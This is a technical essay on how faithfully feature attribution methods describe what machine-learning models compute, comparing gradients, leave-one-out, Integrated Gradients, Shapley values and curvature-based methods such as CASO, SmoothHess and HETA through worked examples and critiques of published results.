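# Faithfulness of feature attributions, and the case for scoring interacting features together

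## What does a feature attribution claim, and what would make it faithful?

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score. A feature is one unit of the input, such as a pixel of a photograph, a word of a sentence, or a column in a table of loan applications. Its score is meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. For images, the scores form a picture the same size as the original, called a saliency map, which is bright where the scores are high. Developers use attributions to find out why a model went wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also describes a use in medicine, where a network predicts a condition from a scan and the attribution shows the doctor which part of the image led to the prediction.

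Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, so an attribution can be unfaithful even when the model reads the scan correctly. Checking faithfulness requires first defining what it means for a feature to have "contributed". There are several definitions, and they can give different numbers for the same model and input.

### Outputs, baselines and masks

Every attribution explains one number. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training also uses a loss, which is large when the model does badly on an example. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Researchers have explained logits, probabilities and losses, and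 the choice matters because, for example, raising the logit for "cat" lowers the probability of "dog" without changing the logit for "dog".

Measuring a contribution also requires a comparison. People who blame an outcome on a cause imagine what would have happened without it, and Sundararajan and colleagues apply this idea to networks by using a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". They suggest a black image for vision models and, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent words in the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists other options, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image and random samples from the training data.

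A mask is a choice of which features keep their values; the rest take their baseline values. Each feature is either kept or not, so n features have 2^n masks, which is eight for three features and over a million for twenty. We write f(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their values.

The simplest way to replace removed features is with a fixed baseline. Another way is to average the model's output over replacement values drawn from the whole dataset, or only over values consistent with the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey point out that in general these two averages agree only when the features are statistically independent. If two columns of a table always hold the same value, a mask that keeps one and zeroes the other produces a row that never occurs in the data.

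### Four scores for one function

The function f = 4·x1·x2 + x3 makes the definitions easy to compare. Each feature is 0 or 1. The output is 0 at the baseline, (0,0,0), and 5 at the input to explain, (1,1,1). Features x1 and x2 together add 4 only when both are present, while x3 adds 1 when present, regardless of the others. Two of the methods need derivatives, so the formula also applies to fractions between 0 and 1.

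The cheapest method is the gradient. The score of feature i is the slope of the output with respect to that feature, at the input x:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The slope is 4·x2 for x1, 4·x1 for x2, and 1 for x3, so the scores at (1,1,1) are 4, 4 and 1. A single backward pass through a network computes all the slopes. Early saliency maps showed their absolute values. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left the absolute-value version out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* because it hides whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

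Leaving one feature out is more direct. Set the feature to its baseline value, run the model again and record the drop:

leave-one-outᵢ = f(all features) − f(all features except i)

Removing x1 lowers the output from 5 to 1, and so does removing x2. Removing x3 lowers it to 4. The scores are again 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 9, although the output to be explained is only 5. The joint effect of x1 and x2 is counted twice because removing either feature eliminates it.

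Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the distance that the feature travels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On this path all three features equal α. The slope for x1 is therefore 4α, which averages 2 as α runs from 0 to 1. The scores are 2, 2 and 1.

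The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline, switch the features on one at a time in some order, and note how much the output rises when feature i arrives. Then average over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by the set S of features that arrive before i gives the standard formula, a sum over every set S that does not contain i:

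φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Three features can be added in six orders. x1 adds 4 in the three orders where it comes after x2 and nothing in the other three, so its average is 2. The average is also 2 for x2 and 1 for x3.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | Change in output per unit of a tiny change in the feature |
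| Leave-one-out | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | Output lost when this feature alone goes |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Share of the total change as all features rise together from the baseline |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Average gain when the feature arrives, over all orders |

Ancona and colleagues explain the gap between 4 and 2 by rewriting leave-one-out as an average slope, like Integrated Gradients. The average is taken as one feature moves from its baseline to its actual value while the others stay fixed. The slope for x1 is 4·x2. Leave-one-out holds x2 at 1, so the average is 4. Integrated Gradients raises x2 from 0 to 1 along with x1, so the average is 2.

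The table has only two distinct rows of scores because of the particular function used. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, as if the feature did nothing, while the other three methods all give it a score of 1. They also show that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value differ on the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 is the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value splits the credit in half, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

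The gradient measures a different kind of quantity from the other three, with different units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study for geoscientists, distinguishes sensitivity, in units of output per unit of input, from attribution, in units of output. For example, at the point (0,0), the function sin(X1) + cos(X2) has a slope of 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, but its whole output of 1 comes from the cosine. Ancona and colleagues make the same distinction, between what they call local and global methods, using a model of two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. An investor can use the slopes, 1.05 and 10, to decide where to put the next dollar. If the investor has already put $1,000 into x1 and $10 into x2, those investments contribute $1,050 and $100 to the final capital.

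Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, meaning that their scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. If the difference in output is 5, a score of 2 accounts for two of those five units, but it could not be read that way if the scores summed to 9. Completeness fixes only the total, however, so scores of (5, 0, 0) would also satisfy it. Further axioms require that a feature that never affects the output score zero, that features with interchangeable roles score the same, and that the scores for a sum of two models be the sums of their scores. Once we choose how to fill in masked features, only the Shapley value satisfies all these axioms together with completeness. Sundararajan and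 colleagues similarly prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats symmetric features alike.

The axioms don't determine the baseline. In the three-feature example, moving it from (0,0,0) to (1,0,0) changes the attributions from 2, 2, 1 to 0, 4, 1 under both methods. The model, the input and the total are the same, but x1 no longer changes between baseline and input, so x2 is credited with the whole joint effect. Similarly, with a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so Integrated Gradients scores those pixels zero even in a photograph of a black cat.

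The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Leave-one-out takes one extra run of the model per feature. Integrated Gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations, according to the paper that introduced it. The exact Shapley value requires the model's output on every mask, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice people estimate it from samples.

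Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues that also found disagreement among six attribution methods on four tasks, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. They think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods make different comparisons. That is plainly right for the function above, but some attributions are still worse than others, since an attribution can fail at the particular job someone uses it for.

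### Faithfulness and plausibility

People first notice whether an explanation looks right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this plausibility, meaning how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and separate it from faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Their example is a system with an extra component, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a justification for each decision. The text will sound sensible, but nothing ties it to what the model computed. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and rejects plausibility as a goal, because persuasion is something an explainer wants, not a property of a good explanation.

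An attribution for an image classifier can be faithful without matching what a person would highlight. One common check measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also highlighted the leaf. The leaf pixels count as errors under this check, but if the network used the leaf to recognise the butterfly, a faithful attribution has to include it.

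Papers that introduce new attribution methods often rely on evidence that their scores are plausible to people. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) unified several methods around the Shapley value under the name SHAP. It reports user studies in which SHAP scores matched human intuition better than those of earlier methods. This is evidence of faithfulness only if the model reaches its predictions the way people would, which is usually in doubt.

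Researchers cannot directly observe a model's reasoning and compare an explanation with it, so they rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Their results can vary across tasks and models, and the thesis describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

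### Four meanings of faithfulness

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects the formulas that machine-learning papers use for faithfulness and similar properties. The formulas are not interchangeable. The word "faithfulness" has at least four meanings across these formulas and the way people talk about explanations.

One is local approximation: the scores, read as slopes, should match the model close to the input. A measure called local infidelity makes random small changes to the input, predicts the effect of each from the scores, and averages the squared error:

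average of [ Σ φᵢ·(change in xᵢ) − (change in f) ]²

In the three-feature example, lowering x1 and x2 from 1 to 0.9 reduces the output by 0.76. The gradient scores predict a fall of 0.8, which makes them faithful by this standard, unlike the Integrated Gradients scores of 2, 2 and 1, which predict a fall of only 0.4.

Many tests check only whether the ranking of the scores predicts what happens when features are removed. Removing a high-scoring feature should do more damage than removing a low-scoring one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, observe that the removal tests they reviewed use only the order of the scores, not their values. All four methods rank x1 and x2 above x3 here, so such a test cannot distinguish them, and scores of 100, 100 and 0.01 would do equally well.

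The result of a faithfulness test can also depend on how many features the tester removes at once. Subhash and colleagues list a version, due to Bhatt and colleagues, that takes all sets of a given size and correlates each set's summed scores with the drop in output when that set is removed. In the example, the correlation for single features is +1. For pairs, the Integrated Gradients scores sum to 4 for x1 and x2 and to 3 for either pair that includes x3, while the drops are 4, 5 and 5, so the correlation is −1. It reverses because, once x1 is gone, removing x2 does not lower the output any further.

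A much stricter requirement is that the scores predict the output on any mask. Lundberg and Lee proposed viewing an explanation as itself a model. For additive attributions, that model is g = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if not, and φ₀ is the output at the baseline. Ancona and colleagues expressed the requirement as a family of conditions called sensitivity-n, under which the scores of every set of n features must sum to exactly the drop in output when that set is removed. Leave-one-out meets the condition for n = 1 by construction but fails it for n = 3, where its scores sum to 9 and the output drops by only 5. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value meet it for n = 3 but fail it for n = 1.

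Neither set of scores is clearly better over all eight masks. Adding the scores 2, 2, 1 of the features present to the baseline predicts four outputs correctly and misses the other four by 2. Subtracting the scores 4, 4, 1 of the features removed from the full output of 5 predicts six correctly and misses two by 4. The first set has the smaller average squared error, but the second predicts more outputs exactly. No additive scores could predict all eight, because removing x1 lowers the output by 4 when x2 is present and by 0 when x2 is absent, and a single score for x1 cannot equal both.

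Finally, people tend to want an explanation that lets them infer how the model would behave if the input were different. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They warn that a user may draw incorrect inferences from an unfaithful explanation and act on them. They also note that a list of scores is not by itself a way to predict an output, so any prediction depends partly on how the user reads the scores.

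Suppose the three-feature function scores loan applications and the applicant's input is (1,0,1), with an output of 1. Leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give 0, 0, 1. These scores predict the output exactly on every mask, because x2 is already at its baseline and no mask can change it. An applicant who takes the zero to mean that x2 does not matter will leave it alone, although changing it would raise the output from 1 to 5. The gradient gives 0, 4, 1, which shows that increasing x2 would raise the output. But the gradient fails the removal ranking on this input, because it ranks x2 first and resetting x2 changes nothing. It is also unreliable for large changes, as the network with the flat stretch showed.

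### Two assumptions under question

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, argued that existing saliency maps generally rest on two assumptions. The first is that the loss is almost linear near the input, so its gradient describes it well enough. The second is that each feature can be scored in isolation, as if all the others stayed fixed.

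The criticism applies best to the plain gradient, which makes both assumptions. Leave-one-out does not need linearity, because it takes a full step to the baseline, but it does test features in isolation. Singla and colleagues count Integrated Gradients among the methods that assume linearity, which seems harsh for a method that averages slopes along a whole path. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value also let the other features vary, which is why both give x1 a score of 2 instead of 4. Their scores do not show that the 2 depends on x2, because both methods give the same scores at the same input to the function 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3, in which no feature's effect depends on another feature.

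To drop the isolation assumption, Singla and colleagues define importance for sets of features. They look for the change to the input that raises the loss most while altering at most k features and staying within a given distance of the original. With k = 1 this reduces to scoring features singly. To drop the linearity assumption, they add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a change Δ to the input,

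loss(x + Δ) ≈ loss(x) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient and H the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the features. Their method CAFO searches for sets with the gradient alone, and CASO includes the Hessian as well.

Either assumption can fail without the other. The one-feature network with the flat stretch is nonlinear, but its single feature has nothing to interact with. In f = 4·x1·x2 + x3, the output is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, and the only curvature comes from the mixed second derivative of x1 and x2, which is 4. When both features go from 1 to 0, the gradient predicts a fall of 8. The Hessian term adds 4, which gives the true fall of 4, whereas a correction that used only each feature's own curvature would add nothing.

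## Does the model's curvature change the explanation?

CASO scores each feature by how much it changes in the loss-raising Δ that the search finds. To isolate the effect of curvature on these scores, Singla and colleagues dropped the penalty that makes CASO's maps sparse. This leaves the objective

maximise over Δ: gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ − λ₂‖Δ‖²

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss, as before, and the last term charges for the squared length of the change at a price λ₂.

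### How curvature bends the gradient

At the maximum, the derivative of the objective with respect to Δ is zero:

g + HΔ − 2λ₂Δ = 0, so Δ = (2λ₂I − H)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix. If H is zero, Δ is g divided by 2λ₂. The scores are then the gradient on a different scale, which gives the same saliency map after normalisation.

When H is not zero, it helps to split g into components along the eigenvectors of H, which are perpendicular directions in input space. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The formula divides a component with curvature h by 2λ₂ − h. Higher curvature means a smaller divisor, so the map stretches the gradient along the directions of highest curvature.

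The price λ₂ has to exceed L/2, where L is the largest eigenvalue. Otherwise the gain from moving along the most curved direction can outgrow the charge, and the objective has no maximum. Singla and colleagues set λ₂ = L/2 + c₁. The divisor is then 2c₁ in the most curved direction and L + 2c₁ in a flat one, so the greatest possible stretch of one relative to the other is

(L + 2c₁) / (2c₁) = 1 + L/(2c₁)

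They use c₁ = 10, so a largest curvature of 1 lengthens the gradient by at most 5%, while a largest curvature of 20 can double its length.

We can apply the formula to the three-feature example by using the output in place of a loss. The gradient at (1,1,1) is (4, 4, 1), and the largest curvature is 4, in the direction where x1 and x2 rise equally. The stretch is 1.2, so CASO changes the gradient's ratio of 4 : 4 : 1 to 4.8 : 4.8 : 1, while Integrated Gradients changed it to 2 : 2 : 1. Both methods respond to the interaction between x1 and x2, but CASO accounts for a further rise above 1, where the slopes get steeper, and Integrated Gradients averages over values between 0 and 1, where they are shallower.

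The amount of stretch also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. Singla and colleagues report that above some threshold the value of c₁ hardly affects the map. This follows from the formula, because a large c₁ brings the ratio close to 1 and turns CASO back into the gradient. The pixel units also affect the map. If the pixels are rescaled so that every slope becomes ten times larger, L becomes a hundred times larger, and curvature has much more influence on the map if c₁ stays at 10.

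### Where a ReLU network's curvature comes from

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Near almost any input, each ReLU stays on one side of its kink, and the whole network behaves like a single linear function:

z = Wᵀx + b

Here z is the list of logits, and column i of W is the gradient of logit i with respect to the input. Let p be the probabilities that softmax computes from z, and let y be the label, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − y, so by the chain rule

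g = W(p − y)

To get the Hessian we differentiate again. W and y stay constant nearby, so only p changes. Raising logit i increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and decreases every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Together these rates form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule then supplies a W on each side:

H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

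The curvature in a given direction is the variance of the logits' slopes in that direction, with each class weighted by its probability. If all the logits rise at the same rate, the probabilities don't change and the loss is flat to second order. Curvature is high when the logits of the likely classes change at very different rates.

The logits are locally linear, so their second derivatives are zero. All the curvature at a point comes from the softmax and the loss, and the layers affect it only by determining W and the logits. A linear classifier with the same W and b would have the same H, however deep the original network is. So CASO corrects for the last step of the computation, whose formula is already known, and doesn't reveal interactions that the layers have learned. Even a classifier whose logits just add up the features generally has mixed second derivatives in its loss. If we explain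 a logit instead of the loss, H is zero and CASO gives the plain gradient.

The closed form does make H much easier to compute with. An image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 150,528 input values, so its Hessian has over 22 billion entries. Singla and colleagues instead decompose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, with one row per class. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, this took about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card.

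### When curvature and gradient point the same way

If H only rescales the gradient g, without changing its direction, the map stays the same. Singla and colleagues prove that this happens in the limit of many classes and high confidence, where H becomes rank one (a single curved direction) with that direction parallel to g.

Their proof assumes that the predicted class has nearly all the probability and that each of the other c − 1 classes has the same tiny probability ε. Ignoring terms in ε², the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has one eigenvalue of cε, c − 2 eigenvalues of ε, and one of zero. Multiplying the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue by W gives a vector parallel to g. With 1,000 classes, the part of the matrix along this eigenvector has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of 1,000ε, and the rest has a norm of about 32ε. H is then roughly a multiple of ggᵀ,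 unless W amplifies the directions with small eigenvalues.

Singla and colleagues left the case of few classes open. For two classes, the result turns out to be exact at any confidence. Write d for the difference between the two logit gradients, W₁ − W₂, and let the first class be the label. Then

g = −p₂d and H = p₁p₂ddᵀ

The only curved direction is d, and g lies along it whether p₁ is 0.51 or 0.99. So for a network that decides whether a scan shows a disease, CASO without its sparsity term always gives the gradient map.

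Three classes are enough to break this. Take p = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) with the first class as the label, and suppose the three logit gradients are perpendicular and have length 1. Using them as coordinates,

g = (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and Hg = (−0.21, 0.192, 0.018)

The angle between these vectors is about 6.5 degrees, so g is no longer an eigenvector of H. But the resulting map barely changes, because L is only 0.445. With c₁ = 10, the CASO solution is 0.14 degrees from the gradient. If the logit gradients were ten times as long, L would be 44.5 and the difference would be about 5.6 degrees.

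The two maps would also agree at high confidence for a simpler reason. As the top probability approaches 1, every entry of diag(p) − ppᵀ approaches zero, and for a given W, so does H. With c₁ fixed at 10, CASO then approaches the gradient regardless of the rank of H, so agreement between the maps doesn't by itself confirm the rank-one explanation.

Singla and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50. They computed the map for each image with and without the Hessian, scaled the two to the same length, and plotted the size of the difference against the model's confidence. The maps were nearly the same at high confidence and often differed substantially at low confidence. They saw a similar trend with SE-ResNet-50, which isn't piecewise linear because it has sigmoid units. The plotted differences are approximate because, according to the appendix,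 exact decompositions were too slow for so many images, so they ran ten steps of gradient descent for each map instead. They checked the rank-one claim by simulating a random linear model. The error of the rank-one approximation fell quickly as they increased the number of classes or the confidence.

None of this measures which map is more faithful. Singla and colleagues conjectured that the second-order map is more faithful at low confidence because it accounts for curvature. The conjecture is reasonable for very small changes to the input, where a second-order expansion of the loss is usually more accurate than a first-order one. It is doubtful for larger changes, because they can switch ReLUs on or off, and the formula for H assumes that this doesn't happen.

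### Smoothing the network to get curvature in the logits

To study interactions in the logits, researchers have to make the kinks count as curvature. One way is to replace every ReLU with softplus, a smooth function with a similar shape:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

Integrated Hessians, an extension of Integrated Gradients to pairs of features, replaces each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth function that comes close to ReLU when its parameter β is large. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) object in *SmoothHess* that smoothing each neuron separately gives little control over the smoothing of the whole network. They leave the network unchanged and smooth its output by averaging it over copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added. They measure interactions with the Hessian of this averaged function.

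Averaging the Hessians of the noisy copies wouldn't work, because each of them is zero. The gradients do vary from copy to copy, however, and Torop and colleagues prove that the Hessian can be recovered from them. With noise δ of standard deviation σ in every feature,

Hessian of the smoothed output = average of [ δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ ] / σ²

At the kink of a single ReLU, the slope is 1 when the noise is positive and 0 when it is negative. Slope and noise are therefore positively correlated, and the formula gives a curvature of about 0.4/σ, which is 0.4 for σ = 1 and 4 for σ = 0.1. Softplus gives β/4 at the same point. The kink has no curvature of its own for these numbers to estimate, so the result depends on how large a neighbourhood the researcher chooses.

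Whether a smoothed Hessian still describes the original model is therefore a question about a particular neighbourhood. Torop and colleagues tested it by using each method's derivatives to predict the original, unsmoothed network at random points within a given distance of the input. These are the average squared errors for the predicted class's logit in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

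| Derivatives used for the prediction | Distance up to 0.25 | Distance up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the original network | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| Gradient averaged over noise | 0.013 | 0.49 |
| Gradient and Hessian with softplus | 0.0021 | 0.25 |
| Gradient and Hessian averaged over noise | 0.00098 | 0.12 |

The noise-averaged gradient and Hessian together had the lowest error in all 18 tested combinations of dataset, output and distance, so the smoothed curvature does contain accurate information about the original network. But much of the improvement comes from averaging the gradient, which alone cuts the error by a factor of 23 at the shorter distance and about 10 at the longer one. Adding the averaged Hessian cuts the error by a further factor of 13 at the shorter distance and about 4 at the longer one.

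Torop and colleagues also used the derivatives to choose small changes to an image meant to change the network's prediction. At a distance of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 62.5% of predictions survived changes based on the noise-averaged gradient and Hessian, compared with 65% for the noise-averaged gradient alone. At a distance of 1, 4.5% survived when the Hessian was included and none survived with the gradient alone. They suggest that the network may be too complicated over that distance for the Hessian to help.

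These distances are short compared with the changes in a removal test. If pixels range from 0 to 1, turning one white greyscale pixel black is already a change of length 1. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it fills in a table of all pairs of features, which has around 10¹⁰ entries for an ImageNet image. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, still list both problems for methods based on the input Hessian, which vanishes in standard ReLU networks and takes too much computation to be practical.

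*Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) uses the softplus replacement to describe a feature's role across a whole dataset. It gives each feature four numbers: the average size of its slope, the variance of that slope, the average size of its own second derivative, and the sum of the average sizes of its mixed second derivatives. In the three-feature example, x1 gets 2, 4, 0 and 4 if we average over the eight possible inputs and skip the rescaling that the method applies first. In the function 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3, it would get 2, 0, 0 and 0. The second and fourth numbers distinguish these two functions, which Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value couldn't do at (1,1,1).

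On a table of Californian house prices, the average slope sizes correlated at 0.96 with average SHAP scores and at 0.98 with an existing gradient-based measure. These correlations don't test the curvature scores, because the average slope is a first-order quantity. A better test used synthetic loan data with an interaction planted between two features. In a network that fitted the data well (R² = 0.99), the interaction heatmap highlighted only that pair. In a smaller network that had failed to learn the task (R² = 0.25), the scores did not match the planted roles. Najafi and colleagues acknowledge that the softplus replacement may shift predictions slightly, so the scores describe a slightly altered version of the trained network.

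### Tiny input changes that rewrite a saliency map

Curvature also determines how quickly a gradient map goes out of date as the input changes. If we change the input by a small δ, then

change in gradient ≈ Hδ

change in output ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g and H now belong to the output being explained. Someone who wants to alter the map without altering the prediction can pick a δ perpendicular to g, which removes the first term in the output, and in a direction of high curvature, which makes Hδ large. For instance, the function x1 + 50·x2² has gradient (1, 0) at the origin, so x1 gets all the credit. Moving x2 to 0.02 raises the output by only 0.02, but the gradient becomes (1, 2) and x2 now ranks first.

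In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to the input pixels of image classifiers. These changes left the output almost unchanged but made the saliency map show whatever they wanted. In one case it showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They related this effect to the geometry of the network and derived an upper bound on how far a map can be manipulated.

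A ReLU network's attribution map is vulnerable to manipulation even though its logits have zero curvature almost everywhere, because the gradient jumps whenever an input crosses a kink. Softplus spreads each jump over a wider range. The slope of a single softplus neuron can change by at most β/4 per unit change in its input, so a small β makes the map harder to manipulate.

The alternative is to train the network to have low curvature, for example by adding a penalty on the size of H to the training loss. If no eigenvalue of H exceeds L in absolute value anywhere near the input, a change of length r can alter the gradient by at most L·r. Reducing the curvature in the example from 100 to 1 would leave the gradient at (1, 0.02) after the same change, so the x1 component would still be much larger. This helps only people who can retrain the model. Retraining produces a different model whose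 gradient is easier to trust, but it does not explain the old one any better.

A rewritten map may still be faithful. In the example, (1, 2) is the correct gradient at the new point, just as (1, 0) was at the old one. The manipulation shows that each gradient describes only a very small region, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses the map to explain how the model handles similar images.

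### Curvature scores for language models

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, brought curvature to language models that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. HETA scores each earlier token for its contribution to the next one:

scoreᵢ = Mᵢ × (0.5·Sᵢ + 0.5·Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is token i's share, between 0 and 1, of the flow from the earlier tokens to the predicted one. HETA computes it from the model's attention weights and the vectors those weights multiply. Sᵢ measures the curvature of the predicted token's log-probability with respect to the embedding of token i, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. Iᵢ measures how much the model's whole probability distribution for the next token shifts when token i is masked.

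They argue for including curvature because a gradient can be zero where a feature still matters. In their example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) at (0,0), the gradient is zero although raising x1 to 2.1 changes the output. But the second derivatives there are also zero, so a Hessian score would miss the feature too. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function doesn't solve the problem, because ten units below the kink, the slope and curvature of softplus with β = 1 are both about 0.00005. Detecting the effect would require a large change to the input, such as masking.

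It is also unclear how far Sᵢ captures interactions between tokens. The formula in the main text multiplies the Hessian by random vectors that are nonzero only for token i, then keeps only token i's entries of the result, so it leaves out every mixed derivative between two tokens. If the features in the three-feature example were tokens, this formula would give 0, 0 and 0, because the only curvature there is between x1 and x2. The appendix instead defines Sᵢ as a sum over all of token i's rows in the Hessian, which would give 4, 4 and 0.

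Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods on four open language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used two tests that perturb tokens according to their attribution scores and measure how the output distribution shifts. On GPT-J, with texts where distracting sentences separate two related words, HETA scored 10.3 on one test and 2.31 on the other, and the best competing scores were 2.05 and 0.50. On Llama 3.1 70B, it scored 9.9 and 2.60, against 1.55 and 0.58. The margins are large, but Iᵢ already measures how the output distribution shifts when a token is masked, which is close to what the tests measure.

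They also built 2,000 passages that join an irrelevant story to a science text containing the answer to a question. They measure the share of the attribution that falls on the relevant words minus the share that falls on the story. HETA's scores are never negative and the shares sum to 1, so the result cannot exceed 1. The reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10, so they cannot come from the formula as printed. Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, labeled the relevant words, although the results table describes the labels as human annotations.

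Pramanik and colleagues compared the full method with five reduced versions on GPT-J to find out what each part contributes. Three versions use one part alone, and the other two remove the attention-based share or make it equal for all tokens. The full method did best. However, no version in this main ablation drops only the Hessian and keeps both the attention-based share and the masking term, so the ablation does not show how much the curvature adds.

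## Does a sparse saliency map show that the model uses few features?

Singla and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty only when studying curvature. With the penalty, most pixels in a CAFO or CASO map score exactly zero. They write that, if the penalties are chosen properly, the map will reflect "the sparsity used by the underlying model". If so, a few bright pixels on a black background would be evidence that the network relied on those pixels and did not use the rest.

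### From counting features to shrinking scores

The penalty replaces the limit of k changed features in the definition of group importance that Singla and colleagues start from. In symbols, the definition is

maximise over x̃: loss(x̃), with ‖x̃ − x‖₀ ≤ k and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

Here ‖·‖₀ counts the features that differ from the original input, and ‖·‖₂ is the length of the change. Each feature's score is the distance it moves in the best x̃.

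This definition does respond to interactions. The three-feature example at (0,0,0) shows this, with the output in place of the loss and ρ = √2. With k = 1, raising x1 or x2 alone adds nothing, so the best change is to raise x3, which adds 1.41 to the output. With k = 2, the best change is to raise x1 and x2 to 1 together, which adds 4.

The trouble is the number of sets to search. The input values of one ImageNet image form over 11 billion pairs, and there are about 50,000 times as many triples. Singla and colleagues therefore replace the count with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and turn both limits into charges. This gives the CAFO objective:

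maximise over Δ: gᵀΔ − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂‖Δ‖₂²

CASO adds the Hessian term ½ΔᵀHΔ. The penalty on squared length is negligible for very small changes, so on its own it leaves some score for every feature with a nonzero slope. The L1 penalty grows by λ₁ per unit of change, however small the change. In CAFO, this penalty always outweighs the gain from changing a feature whose slope is smaller in magnitude than λ₁, so that feature stays unchanged and scores exactly zero.

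To find the best Δ, they alternate between a gradient step on the smooth terms and soft thresholding. Soft thresholding sets values with magnitudes up to a threshold to zero and moves all other values towards zero by that threshold.

### CAFO scores every feature separately

CAFO doesn't actually need this search. Its objective is a sum with one part per feature, gᵢΔᵢ − λ₁|Δᵢ| − λ₂Δᵢ², and we can maximise each part by itself. For positive Δᵢ the derivative is gᵢ − λ₁ − 2λ₂Δᵢ, which is zero at Δᵢ = (gᵢ − λ₁)/(2λ₂). Negative values work the same way with the sign reversed, so the exact solution is

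Δᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − λ₁, 0) / (2λ₂)

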